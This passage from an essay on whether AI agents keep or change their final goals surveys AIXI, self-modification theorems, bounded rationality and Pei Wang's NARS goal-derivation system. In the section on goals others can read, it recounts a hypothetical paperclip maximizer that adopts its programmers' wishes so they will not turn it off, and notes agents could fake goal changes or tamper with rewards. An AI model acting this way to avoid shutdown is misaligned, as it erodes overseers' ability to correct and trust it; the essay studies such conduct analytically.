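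A critic replied with the case of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button that preserves it. Southan and colleagues hold that she is not irrational if she doesn't press the button. The critic argues that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still wants a blue wall and knowingly skips a step needed to get it painted. Southan and colleagues had anticipated this objection and answered that an agent can be means-rational even if it sets itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure comes.

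The disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. If Marian's goal ranks whole futures, including those in which she no longer has it, then leaving the button alone is a bad choice by that goal. Southan and colleagues do not require a goal to rank futures this way. In the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan explained that the paper does not predict that agents will drop their goals, and accepted that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than instrumental rationality.

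Their argument therefore weakens the claim that any rational agent would defend its goals. It does not affect the theorem about realistic agents, because these agents rank whole futures by their present utility function. But an agent will do this only if a designer builds it that way or training produces that result.

### Agents that choose imperfectly

The theorem also assumes that the agent always finds the best action. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, examined what happens without this assumption. They compared agents that sometimes choose actions slightly worse than the best one with agents that choose perfectly but have a slightly wrong utility function, world model or discount factor.

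Wrong knowledge does limited damage. An agent with a slightly wrong utility function pursues it consistently and selects successors that do the same, so the error persists without growing. Imperfect choice can be much worse. If an agent's choices can each fall short of the best by up to ε, the most it can have lost by cycle t is, up to a constant factor,

ε / γ^(t−1), with an upper limit of 1/(1 − γ),

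where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is the most that any agent could obtain. The loss is the value the agent forgoes from cycle t onwards, as someone with the original goal would measure it in cycle t.

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, this is 0.01 in the first cycle and about 1 in cycle 45, and it stays at its maximum of 10 from cycle 67 onward. For an error of the same size in the utility function, the corresponding figure is 0.2 in every cycle.

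Discounting causes the growth. A successor that achieves nothing from 66 cycles in the future onwards loses 10 units of value as measured at that time, but less than 0.01 as measured today. An agent that tolerates errors of 0.01 may therefore accept it. Lighter discounting slows the decline. If γ is 0.999 and the error is again a thousandth of the maximum value, total loss takes about 6,900 cycles.

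Tětek and colleagues stress that these are worst cases, and that not every such agent would do so badly. The agents they study can rewrite themselves without limit, and no human corrects them. Even so, their result is a reason not to infer from the earlier theorem that an almost perfect maximizer would almost perfectly preserve its goal. Every practical approximation of AIXI chooses imperfectly, so a fixed goal in its original program would not guarantee a fixed goal in its successors.

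### Goals that others can read

In Omohundro's third exception, an agent may serve its original goal by adopting a different one, because other agents may then treat it better. This exception does not depend on the agent making a mistake.

Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game between an AI and a person, Alice, who can be nice or mean. To put numbers on it, suppose the AI wants paperclips and gets 10 if Alice is nice and 2 if she is mean. It promises her a gift of 3 paperclips if she is nice. Once she has been nice, the AI ends up with more paperclips if it withholds the gift. Alice foresees this and is mean, so the AI gets 2. Now suppose the AI first rewrites its utility function so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 5, and lets Alice verify the change. Keeping the promise is then worth 7 and breaking it 5, so Alice can trust the AI. It ends up with 7 paperclips instead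 of 2, which is better by its original goal. A threat can become credible in the same way.

Such a change usually requires three conditions. The agent must expect to do better by its old utility function, it must care how others treat it, and the others must be able to observe its utility function at least in part. The last condition is hard to meet because an agent that could fake the change would get the same benefit without giving up its goal. In the story that opens the paper, a paperclip maximizer starts giving weight to its programmers' wishes so that they will not turn it off, then rewrites its code to make its goals easier to read. When it becomes powerful enough to dominate humanity, it no longer wants to, and it searches its own code for any hidden mechanism that would restore the old goal.

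How much an agent would change its goal depends on its rivals. An AI far more powerful than everyone else has no reason to change its goal. One that faces a few strong agents may add terms to its utility function for promises and threats. Miller and colleagues suggest that AIs competing with many equals on the edge of survival might give up nearly all their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function. Coercion can also make an agent change its goal. According to *Rational agents have universal drives*, a defeated military system would accept a new utility function that kept part of its old goals if the alternative was destruction.

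This does not contradict the theorem about realistic agents, because the theorem assumes that percepts do not depend on how an agent has modified itself, and Alice's behaviour does depend on it. The agent in her game still judges the change by its present goal, as Omohundro says it will, but it does not follow that a successor with a different goal will achieve less of the present one. A maximizer can therefore have good reason to acquire a new final goal, and afterwards it has no reason to return to the old one.

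### Why assume a fixed goal at all?

All these arguments begin with an agent that already has a final goal governing everything it does. In *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?*, the blogger nostalgebraist asks where such an agent would come from. The essay describes the usual picture as a "wrapper", a fixed goal around a set of flexible abilities. The agent uses these abilities to play chess or prove theorems, and the wrapper determines when it uses them. Nothing that happens inside the wrapper can change it. AIXI, with its fixed sum of rewards, is an especially pure case.

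Nostalgebraist argues that people have no such wrapper. Their goals change over time, often with their approval, yet they far surpass other apes in ability. Goal preservation would explain why a wrapper lasts once it exists, but not why evolution or machine learning would produce one. Whether an AI has a wrapper matters for safety, because an AI without one might be uncertain about morality and open to persuasion.

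One reply to *why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* argues that unstable goals tend to become stable. Its example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon. Human Alice has a reason to chain up the werewolf, and the werewolf has a reason to undo whatever she has done. Both would do better to agree on a compromise goal and stick to it than to keep working against each other. On this view, an agent can start with unstable goals and still end up with a stable one, because each of its temporary selves can see that stability would be useful, though they disagree about which goal to make permanent.

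Omohundro describes another pressure in the same direction. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can travel in circles forever, and rivals can exploit this. He expects a self-improving system to find and remove such flaws until it maximizes a utility function. But this argument, like the axioms behind the reward hypothesis, concerns preferences held at one time and does not rule out a later change. Nostalgebraist makes the same point about the wider literature on consistent preferences, where writers tend to assume that preferences don't change.

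Other respondents doubt that the pressure towards a single goal is strong. One describes a learning system's values as a range of tendencies that depend on the situation and change as the system meets new situations. For instance, a person whose ordinary moral rules give little guidance on which charity to support may turn to utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is whatever produces the most well-being. Where utilitarianism conflicts with the older rules, the person may limit or reject it. A later commenter expects training data to influence a system's goals far more than any general tendency towards a wrapper. Pei Wang also denies that an intelligent system's goals must stay stable.

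The argument that an agent would keep its goals is most convincing for agents like Alice, who can foresee that their successive goals will conflict. It is weaker when the later goal fills a gap, as with the person choosing a charity, because the change sacrifices little or nothing the person already valued. Yet that person still protects the older rules by adopting the new principle only where it does not override them, so a mind with no single final goal may still defend the goals it has.

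## The objection that expected value presupposes known options and an accurate model

The theorem that a realistic agent preserves its goal assumes that the agent can calculate the expected value of every change it might make. Several critics of AIXI doubt that any agent could do this outside a small, well-defined problem. Their objection amounts to an argument with four premises:

1. To calculate expected value, an agent needs a list of its possible actions and of the courses events might take.
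2. It needs probabilities for the results of each action.
3. It needs a settled way to score those results.
4. In an open environment, none of these is available.

If the objection's premises hold, intelligence in an open environment can't consist in maximizing expected value. Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues (2013), in *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, call an environment open if nobody can describe it fully in advance, because it is too complex and keeps changing, possibly into states nobody has seen before. Wang and Hammer, in *Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI*, attribute similar requirements to decision theory, reinforcement learning and AIXI, and add that the agent must have the resources to do the computation.

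### Listing the options

AIXI chooses from a fixed list of basic actions, such as commands to a robot's motors, and everything else it does is a sequence of these. A defender can therefore say that the list of options is complete, because the robot's builder knows which commands its motors accept. Wang and Hammer accept that in principle all of a system's actions could be combinations of basic operations, but they reply that there are usually infinitely many combinations and that decisions seldom happen at that level. Someone furnishing a room chooses between arrangements of furniture, not muscle movements, and has to think of an arrangement before judging it. Wang and Hammer also cite research on human decisions, which found that diagnosing a problem and designing a solution often matter far more than the final choice.

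Heylighen concludes that any realistic utility function is "physically uncomputable", because even a computer made of every particle in the universe could not examine all the options. A chess player has about 30 possible moves at each turn, and a game has about 60 turns, which gives 30^60, or roughly 4 × 10^88, sequences of moves, more than the number of particles in the universe. A language model that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10,000^500, or 10^2000, possible answers. Heylighen calls this a low estimate, since such models commonly use ten times as many word fragments.

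The arithmetic is correct, but it does not establish the conclusion by itself. A utility function can be easy to compute for any one answer even if there are 10^2000 possible answers. For example, a computer can count the different words in an answer in a fraction of a second. Finding the best answer can be easy too. If each word adds to the score independently of the others, a program needs only 5 million evaluations to compare 10,000 words at each of 500 positions. If each word's contribution also depends on the word before it, the program needs about 50 billion evaluations, which an ordinary computer can do in minutes. Heylighen therefore needs a further claim, which he takes from the cyberneticist Ross Ashby, that real decisions involve a vast number of interacting variables whose effects nobody can assess separately.

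Chess is a good test of this claim, because the pieces interact and nobody knows a shortcut to perfect play. Yet Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and today's programs are far stronger than any person. Such programs look at a tiny fraction of the possible continuations and estimate how good the resulting positions are. Heylighen accepts that these rules of thumb avoid the explosion of possibilities. He thinks language models avoid it too, by picking plausible next words instead of comparing whole answers. His numbers therefore show that exhaustive search, which AIXI's formula prescribes, is infeasible, but they don't rule out every method of approximating the maximum.

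His argument is stronger when he asks how an approximation finds out where to look. The only widely applicable rule of thumb he knows is hill-climbing, repeatedly taking the step that most improves some estimate of progress. That estimate has to cover single steps as well as final results, and a distant goal doesn't provide a way to evaluate single steps. A chess program can learn an estimate from millions of games against itself because the rules are known and every game has a clear result. An agent with one attempt at an unfamiliar task can't learn this way, and an estimate that looks sensible may lead it in the wrong direction.

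### When the goal misleads the search

*Abandoning Objectives*, by Lehman and Stanley (2011), showed that a sensible estimate can mislead badly. They used an evolutionary method that starts with simple neural networks, copies the best with random changes, and gradually adds nodes and connections. Each network steered a simulated robot through a maze for a fixed time, using six sensors for the distance to obstacles and four for the direction of the goal.

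Lehman and Stanley compared three ways of selecting the networks to copy. The first favoured robots that finished close to the goal. The second, novelty search, favoured robots that finished far from where others had finished. It scored each robot by the average distance from where it finished to the nearest finishing positions among the current robots and an archive of earlier ones. The third, a control, selected networks at random.

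| Maze | Selection by distance to goal | Selection by novelty | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, runs solved | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Medium, average number of robots tested | 56,334 | 18,274 | – |
| Hard, runs solved | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard with two outer walls removed, runs solved | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | – |

The hard maze has dead ends close to the goal, while the correct route first leads away from it. A robot partway along that route finishes farther from the goal than one stuck in a dead end, so selection by distance eliminates the first robot. Novelty search keeps it as a stepping stone, because no robot has finished there before. Lehman and Stanley compare the maze to a finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when people pull, so they have to push their fingers further in before they can get them out.

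A harder task gave a similar result. Over 50 runs with a simulated two-legged robot, novelty search produced robots that walked 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres when robots were scored by distance walked. The best robot walked 13.7 metres with novelty search and 6.8 metres with distance scoring.

Novelty search is limited in the maze with missing walls because a robot outside the maze can always finish somewhere new without learning anything about navigation. The method also depends on someone choosing a suitable measure of difference. When Lehman and Stanley counted two robots as different only if they finished at different distances from the goal, novelty search solved the hard maze in just 11 of 40 runs.

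None of this shows that AIXI would get stuck, because AIXI compares whole sequences of actions and would move away from the goal if that led to more reward in the end. The distance to the goal was only a proxy for reaching it. Lehman and Stanley still used the goal itself to decide when a run had succeeded, so their experiments give no reason to change the goal. They are evidence that an agent with limited computing power may reach a fixed goal more reliably if it does not choose every step by apparent progress.

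Research on AI systems that improve themselves gives mixed evidence on the same question. *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) describes a coding agent that rewrites its own program and keeps an archive of earlier versions. When each new version had to build on the latest one instead of any version in the archive, the agent made very little progress on SWE-bench, a set of software tasks. *RSI-Env* (2026), by contrast, reports some advantages of a definite target. A system that improved itself with feedback from benchmarks solved 18.0 percent of the command-line tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1 at least once in three attempts, against 9.0 percent for a system with only a general, open-ended goal. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, the scores were 60.0 and 56.7 percent, a difference of one problem in 30. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, the system with the open-ended goal scored higher,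 with 77.2 percent against 65.6 percent.

### Predicting without the true model

AIXI needs only to have the true environment among its hypotheses, a condition that statisticians call realizability and game theorists call a "grain of truth". This is weaker than the accurate model of the world that critics often say expected value requires.

Some of Wang and Hammer's objections to probabilities also don't apply to AIXI. They point out that the exact state of an open environment may never recur, so an agent can't learn what follows each state. This is a problem for textbook reinforcement learning, but AIXI's hypotheses can use the whole history to predict what will happen in a new situation.

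For prediction alone, AIXI doesn't need any of its hypotheses to be true. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare hypotheses to experts whom an agent trusts to different degrees. If the error on each percept is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability the agent gave to what happened, then the agent's total error can exceed that of an expert with starting weight w by at most log₂(1/w). For a program of 1,000 bits, with weight 2^(−1000), the excess is at most 1,000 bits, whatever produces the percepts and however long the agent lives. AIXI therefore need not assume that the world is computable to predict nearly as well as any computable predictor.

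But all the experts may be bad. Suppose a coin is fair, but an agent has only two hypotheses, that it lands heads three times in four or that it lands tails three times in four. Each head multiplies the odds of the heads hypothesis by three, and each tail divides them by three. After 55 heads and 45 tails, an ordinary result for a fair coin, the odds favor the heads hypothesis by 3^10, or about 59,000 to 1. Later tosses will reverse these odds, and the agent will alternate forever between being nearly certain of one hypothesis and nearly certain of the other.

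Suppose the agent may bet on each toss, winning 1 if it is right and losing 1.2 if it is wrong. When it is nearly certain of a hypothesis, it expects to gain 0.45 per toss, but it actually loses 0.1 on average. It would do better not to bet, but it will never learn this, however much experience it has. The guarantee about prediction still holds, since the agent's total error is never more than one bit above that of the better hypothesis.

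Demski and Garrabrant list such endless swings among the problems that can arise when the true environment is not among the agent's hypotheses. The agent's probabilities may also not match actual frequencies, and it may be badly wrong about averages, hidden quantities and causes. They also note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well, as opposed to predicting well, all assume realizability. Some worlds lie outside AIXI's hypotheses, though a fair coin does not, because its probabilities are computable.

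### An agent inside its world

AIXI considers only worlds that a computer can simulate. This excludes any world that contains AIXI, because no computer can run AIXI exactly. A physical agent has a related problem. An exact model of its world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so it would not fit in the agent's memory.

A defender can answer that a short description may cover a very large world. A few laws of physics and a starting state might fit on a small computer. Demski and Garrabrant accept this, but an agent that stored this description could work out only a few of its consequences. To update its confidence in a hypothesis, the agent has to know how probable the hypothesis made the evidence. If it can't calculate this, it doesn't know whether an observation counts for or against the hypothesis.

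An agent that knows its own program faces a different problem. Suppose it may take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar bill and is certain that it will take the ten. The usual formula for the expected value of taking the five then divides by the probability of taking the five, which is zero. Allowing for a small chance of error doesn't necessarily help. In another of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It expects going right to turn out badly because it would be malfunctioning. If this is its only reason for going left, it has learned nothing about the paths. AIXI avoids the problem because the theory treats its actions as inputs from outside the world.

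An accurate model is even harder to obtain when the environment contains other agents. Demski and Garrabrant imagine someone mapping an unfinished road whose builders will read the map and deliberately build a different route, so no map can be accurate. Similarly, if two agents try to predict each other by simulating each other, they will never finish.

Meulemans and colleagues give the most complete reply. Their agents predict their own actions as well as their percepts, and their hypotheses are whole universes that include the agent. The agents rely on reflective oracles, which avoid contradictions by answering at random where any definite answer would be wrong. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the true universe is then among the hypotheses, so the agents' predictions approach the truth.

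This can change what the agents do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. An agent that plays against an exact copy of itself and predicts its own choice can treat that choice as evidence of what the copy will do, so it has a reason to cooperate.

These agents show that an agent can be part of the world and still have the truth among its hypotheses. But like AIXI, they need unlimited computing power, so the result is of little use for a robot whose memory can't hold a full description of the house it cleans.

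### A world bigger than the agent

*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis as the idea that the world is so many times larger than the agent that it always seems to the agent to be changing.

Suppose a cleaning robot alternates between a week in a workshop, where 90 percent of the floor tiles get dirty each day, and a week in a bedroom, where 10 percent do. It can store only one number, its forecast. Any fixed forecast between 10 and 90 percent is wrong by 40 percentage points on average. If the robot instead uses each day's figure as its forecast for the next, it is wrong by 80 points on the first day of each week and right on the other six, for an average error of about 11 points. The pattern never changes, but a robot with so little memory does best to act as if it did. A robot that could store both numbers could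 learn them once and stop learning.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, wanted a setting in which no agent could escape the problem by growing. In ordinary reinforcement learning, designers can in principle enlarge an agent until it exceeds its environment, and AIXI has unlimited capacity. Lewandowski and colleagues place the agent inside an environment that can run any program. One example is the Game of Life, an unbounded grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its current colour and those of its eight neighbours. An agent is a pattern in a finite part of the grid, so the environment always has more capacity than the agent.

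They propose a measure called interactivity:

interactivity = K(future behaviour) − K(future behaviour, given past behaviour),

where K is again the length of the shortest program that produces something. The measure is high if the agent's future behaviour is complex but its past makes that behaviour predictable. Because K is uncomputable, a practical version uses prediction errors. It takes the errors of a predictor frozen at the present moment and subtracts those of the same predictor if it goes on learning.

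Lewandowski and colleagues prove that an agent that maximizes this practical version is limited by its capacity and that, if it stops learning, it does worse than it could. The second claim is nearly true by definition, since the two predictors are identical once learning stops, which makes the score zero. In their experiment, the agent observed only its own actions. Deep linear networks sustained their interactivity, with larger ones reaching higher levels, but a standard nonlinear network's performance collapsed. So sustained adaptation is hard even when an agent's score depends on it. The task was artificial, however, and provides little evidence about agents that seek reward in the physical world.

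Interactivity is also a fixed standard. The agent has to keep changing its behaviour and predictions to score well, but the formula for the score stays the same. A big world is therefore a good reason for an agent never to stop learning and to keep revising its instrumental goals as it learns, but a change in its final goal would need a separate argument.

### Scoring what happens

Heylighen doubts that anyone could write down a complete utility function even for buying a household product. The buyer may care about price, safety, durability, beauty, sustainability and much else. Even with only 24 criteria, the buyer would have to put a number on the product's elegance and decide whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or only one and a half times. The scores might also not add up in a simple way. He argues that most of our values are implicit, so we can't state them well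 enough to program them.

Wang and Hammer raise a similar problem for an agent with many conflicting goals. Usually no single function can evaluate every action against all the goals in the time available, and the goals will change. They want the agent to work out how desirable a situation is as part of the problem it solves, instead of being given that evaluation at the start.

AIXI's reward is a single number, so the person who sends it does not have to state 24 weights. A buyer who can't explain how elegance compares with safety can still say which of two kettles is better, and a reward can record that judgement. But as Wang and Hammer point out, theories that simply assume a value function leave the practitioner to supply it. With AIXI, somebody still has to give sensible rewards for situations that nobody foresaw, to an agent that may be able to tamper with them.

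In *Open-Ended Motivations*, Goertzel objects to combining the scores for an action's possible outcomes into a single expected reward, because the good and bad scenarios cancel out. He would rather keep both in view, since each might teach the agent something. Suppose a cleaning robot thinks a carpet is equally likely to be synthetic or wool, and washing it scores +10 if it is synthetic and −10 if it is wool. The expected reward is 0, the same as for doing nothing, which leaves out the most useful fact, that the result depends on the material.

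A decision theorist would reply that the robot must still either wash the carpet or leave it. Wang and Hammer, who reject most of decision theory's assumptions, agree that making a decision eventually means choosing among alternatives. In their system, beliefs and desires are matters of degree, but the system either commits to pursuing a goal or does not.

When AIXI averages, it also keeps both hypotheses, as with the two levers, and counts the value of finding out which is true. Suppose the robot can read the carpet's label, losing 1 point, and then wash the carpet only if it is synthetic. The expected score is 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4, so AIXI would read the label.

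This reply shows that the robot must choose an action, but not that it must choose the one with the highest average reward. It could choose the action with the best worst case, or rule out any action that risks ruining a carpet. The reply also doesn't answer a deeper part of Goertzel's complaint. He wants an agent to be able to redefine its actions and rewards as it thinks about the scenarios, perhaps so that different kinds of action have different kinds of reward. AIXI can learn that washing wool and washing nylon have different results, but it can't conclude that the harm of a ruined carpet and the harm of a dirty one shouldn't be combined into a single number.

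Goertzel considers expected reward a useful tool if an agent treats each calculation as relative to its assumptions, but he objects to building those assumptions permanently into the system. In OpenCog, the AI architecture he works on, the reward function can be part of the knowledge that the system refines. He offers this as a direction for research and acknowledges that his essay doesn't spell out the supporting arguments in detail.

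### Too little knowledge and too little time

Wang (2011), in *The assumptions on knowledge and resources in models of rationality*, bases his theory on the Assumption of Insufficient Knowledge and Resources, under which an intelligent system has finite processing power, must respond in real time, and must accept problems that nobody anticipated. He defines intelligence as the ability to do one's best under these conditions. Research on such limits is called bounded rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* says it includes both models that weaken the assumptions of expected utility theory and models that reject them. Wang rejects these assumptions and argues that minor revisions of the traditional models will not be enough.

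The assumption also changes the reason for preferring simple hypotheses. Solomonoff's theory treats them as more likely to be true. Wang and Hammer prefer them only because they take less memory and time to use, so in their system simplicity affects how much processing a hypothesis gets but not how likely it is judged to be true.

Time limits also vary. A robot may have a minute to plan one route and two seconds to plan another. Wang and Hammer argue that reinforcement learning can't handle such variation because it produces fixed algorithms. This is too strong, since many chess programs can stop at any moment and play the best move found so far. But an agent also has to decide how long to think, and if it calculates the expected benefit of further thought, that calculation takes time too.

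The usual defence of AIXI is that it is an ideal for real systems to approximate. Kim and Lee explain that assuming a perfect learner lets researchers set aside practical problems such as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses old skills while learning new ones. Researchers can then study separately what an agent in an ever-changing environment should aim for.

Wang and Hammer reply that finding the best decision with sufficient resources is a different problem from finding the best decision with insufficient resources. For example, a student with three hours for an exam may do best to answer every question fully, in order. With only one hour, the student should not just follow the first third of that plan, but look for the questions that earn the most marks per minute. Similarly, attention and forgetting help a mind with limited capacity but are of no use to AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant,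 who value idealized theories, also think that embedded agents face problems different in kind from those AIXI solves.

This objection is strong against AIXI as a design to imitate, but weaker against its use of a fixed standard. We can still use a fixed standard to compare agents that lack the resources to reach the highest score. For example, the marks available for each exam question are the same whether the exam lasts one hour or three, and an examiner can use them to compare two students who were both short of time.

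Wang's assumption does not by itself require final goals to change. Nivel and colleagues adopt it, and expect their system only to do its best, not to behave optimally. They built a prototype that learned to take part in spoken and gestural dialogue by observing people. The system adds and removes parts of its own program as it learns, but they do not let it rewrite how it manages its motivations, because it might then override the constraints its designers imposed.

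Wang and Hammer argue that a system short of knowledge and time can't check every decision against its original goal, so in practice it acts on the goals that are active at the moment. It derived those goals from earlier ones, often by considering one goal without the others, and they may now conflict with the goal they came from.

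## Goals derived from experience: Pei Wang's proposal

Pei Wang's Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) is designed to allow this kind of goal drift. "Non-axiomatic" means that the system can revise any of its beliefs. Wang has worked on NARS since the 1990s, on the assumption that it will always lack sufficient knowledge and time.

*The self-organization of goals*, a section of Wang's book *A General Theory of Intelligence*, calls a goal original if someone imposes it on the system, and derived if the system produces it from another goal. In animals, innate drives are original and all other motives are derived. No single action can achieve an original goal such as surviving or serving people, so an intelligent system must work out intermediate goals, and it may need different ones each time.

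### How NARS processes a goal

*Motivation Management in AGI Systems* describes the procedure. For a cleaning robot, it would run as follows:

1. The owner gives the robot an original goal, "the floor is clean", with a priority.
2. The robot works on its goals in turn, choosing those with high priority more often. It first checks whether the floor is already clean, and then whether one of its basic operations would clean it directly.
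3. If neither is the case, it looks for a belief that links the goal to a means, such as "if the vacuum cleaner runs, the floor becomes clean".
4. Running the vacuum cleaner becomes a candidate goal. The robot does not pursue it yet, but adjusts its desire-value, which measures how desirable it is in view of all the goals considered so far.
5. If the desire-value is high enough and the robot believes it can run the vacuum cleaner, it adopts this as a goal and pursues it alongside the first one.
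6. All priorities decay with time. When memory runs short, the robot deletes the goals with the lowest priority.

The fourth step reduces the risk that the robot pursues one goal and then discovers that it has ruined a more important one. The sixth step is needed because many goals have no natural end. A robot never finishes protecting itself, for example, so it stops working on that goal when other goals become more urgent.

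### Desire measured by evidence

NARS attaches two numbers to every belief. Wang and Hammer define them by the amount of evidence. If w⁺ is the evidence for a statement and w is all the evidence for and against it, then

frequency f = w⁺/w and confidence c = w/(w + 1).

If the vacuum cleaner has run nine times and cleaned the floor every time, the belief that it cleans the floor has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9. After 99 successes, the confidence is 0.99. Confidence can approach 1 but never reach it, because new evidence may always arrive.

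Wang explained the need for a second number in *Belief Revision in Probability Theory* (1993). When two sources disagree, a sensible compromise depends on how much evidence each has, and a single probability does not record this. A probability of 0.5 for heads may express complete ignorance about a coin or the result of a thousand tosses. The argument is an objection to systems that store only one probability for each statement, but not to AIXI, which keeps its whole history and a weight for every hypothesis.

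The desire-value of a statement S is the frequency and confidence of "S implies D", where D is a state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. The frequency is the share of S's consequences that the system believes are good for its goals, and the confidence shows how much evidence this share is based on. D is used only to define desire-values. Nobody specifies its content, and NARS does not store it.

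To reach a decision, Hahm, Xu and Wang (2021), in *Goal Generation and Management in NARS*, combine the two numbers into an expectation:

e = c × (f − 0.5) + 0.5.

Without any evidence, e is 0.5. The system actively pursues a goal only if e exceeds a threshold, which Hahm and colleagues describe as a personality parameter that sets how cautious the system is.

### Two goals and one vacuum cleaner

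A means inherits its desire-value from the goal it serves. Xu (2026), in *Anti-Goal Reasoning*, uses the standard NARS formula for deduction. If the belief that links means and goal has frequency f₁ and confidence c₁, and the goal's desire-value is f₂ and c₂, the means receives

f = f₁f₂ and c = f₁f₂c₁c₂.

Suppose the robot wants a clean floor with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9, and believes with the same frequency and confidence that vacuuming will achieve it. Vacuuming then receives a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

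The robot also wants a quiet house, again with frequency 1 and confidence 0.9. It believes with frequency 1 and confidence 0.8 that the house will be quiet if the vacuum cleaner stays off. Leaving it off therefore receives frequency 1 and confidence 0.72. Evidence for leaving it off is evidence against running it, so the goal of a quiet house gives vacuuming frequency 0 and confidence 0.72.

Wang and Hammer's revision rule pools the two bodies of evidence. The amount of evidence w follows from the definition of confidence c as w = c/(1 − c), so a confidence of 0.81 corresponds to 4.26 units of evidence and a confidence of 0.72 to 2.57 units.

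| Goals considered | Evidence for vacuuming | Evidence against | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean floor | 4.26 | 0 | 1 | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| Quiet house | 0 | 2.57 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
| Both | 4.26 | 2.57 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.61 |

With a threshold of 0.7, the robot would vacuum if it considered only the floor, but not if it considered both goals. Its confidence is higher with both goals because it has more evidence, even though that evidence is mixed.

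The robot may then think of sweeping, which is silent and cleans the floor nine times out of ten. If its confidence in this belief is 0.9, sweeping receives a frequency of 0.9, a confidence of 0.73 and an expectation of 0.79, so the robot sweeps. It considers candidates as they come to mind and checks whether each has enough support, without listing every way of cleaning a floor or looking for the best one.

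A means receives less support the more steps it is from the goal. If every belief in the chain has a frequency of 1 and a confidence of 0.9, a means seven steps away from the clean floor has an expectation of 0.72, and one eight steps away has 0.69, which is below the threshold. A remote means therefore needs support from several goals, or from the same goal by several routes. Hahm and colleagues expect the system will usually have to derive a goal many times before pursuing it.

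NARS can also learn the beliefs that link means to goals. *DriftScript* (Brady, 2026), a paper on a programming language for such systems, gives an example in which the system twice observes that it sees food, grabs, and then has food. When it next sees food and has the goal of having food, it grabs, although nobody has given it a rule. In another example, the goal is to be inside a locked building, and the system picks up a key and then unlocks the door. Brady cautions that such plans may fail, depending on the available time, the priorities and the threshold, and that nothing guarantees longer chains will succeed.

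### Why derived goals outlive their parents

Suppose the robot finds that toys on the floor block the vacuum cleaner, and derives the goal of putting them in a box. Later the owner buys a second machine for the floors, and the robot's goal of cleaning them fades. A NARS robot may still go on putting toys in the box, whereas a subroutine in a conventional program ends when the routine that called it ends.

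In 1937, the psychologist Gordon Allport described this pattern in people and called it the functional autonomy of motives. Something a person first does as a means becomes a motive in its own right. This can lead to what Wang calls "goal alienation", in which the derived goal no longer helps the goal it came from or even interferes with it. For example, the robot might spend so long sorting toys that it never cleans the floor.

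Wang gives three reasons for letting derived goals become independent. Keeping track of where every goal came from and checking this each time would take too much memory and time. A derived goal may also have become useful for other goals, or its parent goal may return, as hunger does. And a system with limited knowledge cannot be sure that a derived goal has lost its value just because its parent is gone.

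A designer could instead allow only derived goals that the system can prove consistent with its original ones. Wang accepts that this is possible, but says the resulting systems would lack intelligence, like ordinary computers that do only what users literally ask. Proof requires certainty about consequences, which a system that learns from experience never has. He writes of goal alienation, "To ban it means to ban intelligence all together." He adds that alienated goals include much of what people admire in one another, such as love of music or of science for its own sake.

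This conclusion is too strong, because a designer has options between demanding proof and letting goals drift. A robot could note that it boxes toys for the sake of the floor, and review the goal when its owner buys the second machine. The review would take some time and could be wrong, but it wouldn't require certainty. Hahm and colleagues say that NARS keeps a limited record of each goal's origin, and that users can keep an original goal from fading by entering it again from time to time. Wang's argument shows that a learning system can't guarantee that its derived goals will stay in line with its original ones, but it doesn't show that the system shouldn't try to keep them in line.

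### Goal generation in practice

Hahm and colleagues describe how NARS keeps a table of accumulated desires for each concept, next to its table of beliefs. A new goal first updates this table, and NARS considers acting on the goal only when it selects that desire again later. Besides deduction, NARS can derive goals by induction, abduction (reasoning from an effect to a possible cause) and analogy. These goals are educated guesses, which further evidence may support or undermine.

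In one example, the system's only original goal is to reach a finish line, and it knows that it can jump. When an obstacle blocks its way, the system derives the goal of jumping over it. In another example, a car has the goals of driving forward and of not hitting pedestrians. The two are compatible until a pedestrian appears in the road. The second goal then provides evidence for braking and against driving, which can outweigh the evidence for driving on.

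These examples show how the mechanism works, but the paper gives no success rates and compares NARS with other systems only in design, not in measured performance. In both examples, the derived goals still serve the goals they were derived from, so neither tests the most distinctive part of Wang's theory, a derived goal that persists on its own and changes the system's long-term behavior.

### Wanting something not to happen

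The robot in the earlier example can achieve its goal of a quiet house by doing nothing. In July 2026 Xu showed that goals of this kind can mislead NARS. Programmers have often represented "avoid being hurt" as the goal "not hurt". But a system will pursue any action after which its goal tends to hold. Someone who crosses a road is almost always unhurt afterwards, so crossing the road looks like a good way to avoid getting hurt.

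In Xu's version, a system can press a button. It believes that pressing while a light is on leads to hurt with a frequency of 0.7, and that pressing over all occasions is followed by no hurt with a frequency of 0.9. If the goal is "not hurt", the second belief supports pressing more strongly than the first opposes it, so the system may press even when the light is on and pressing is dangerous.

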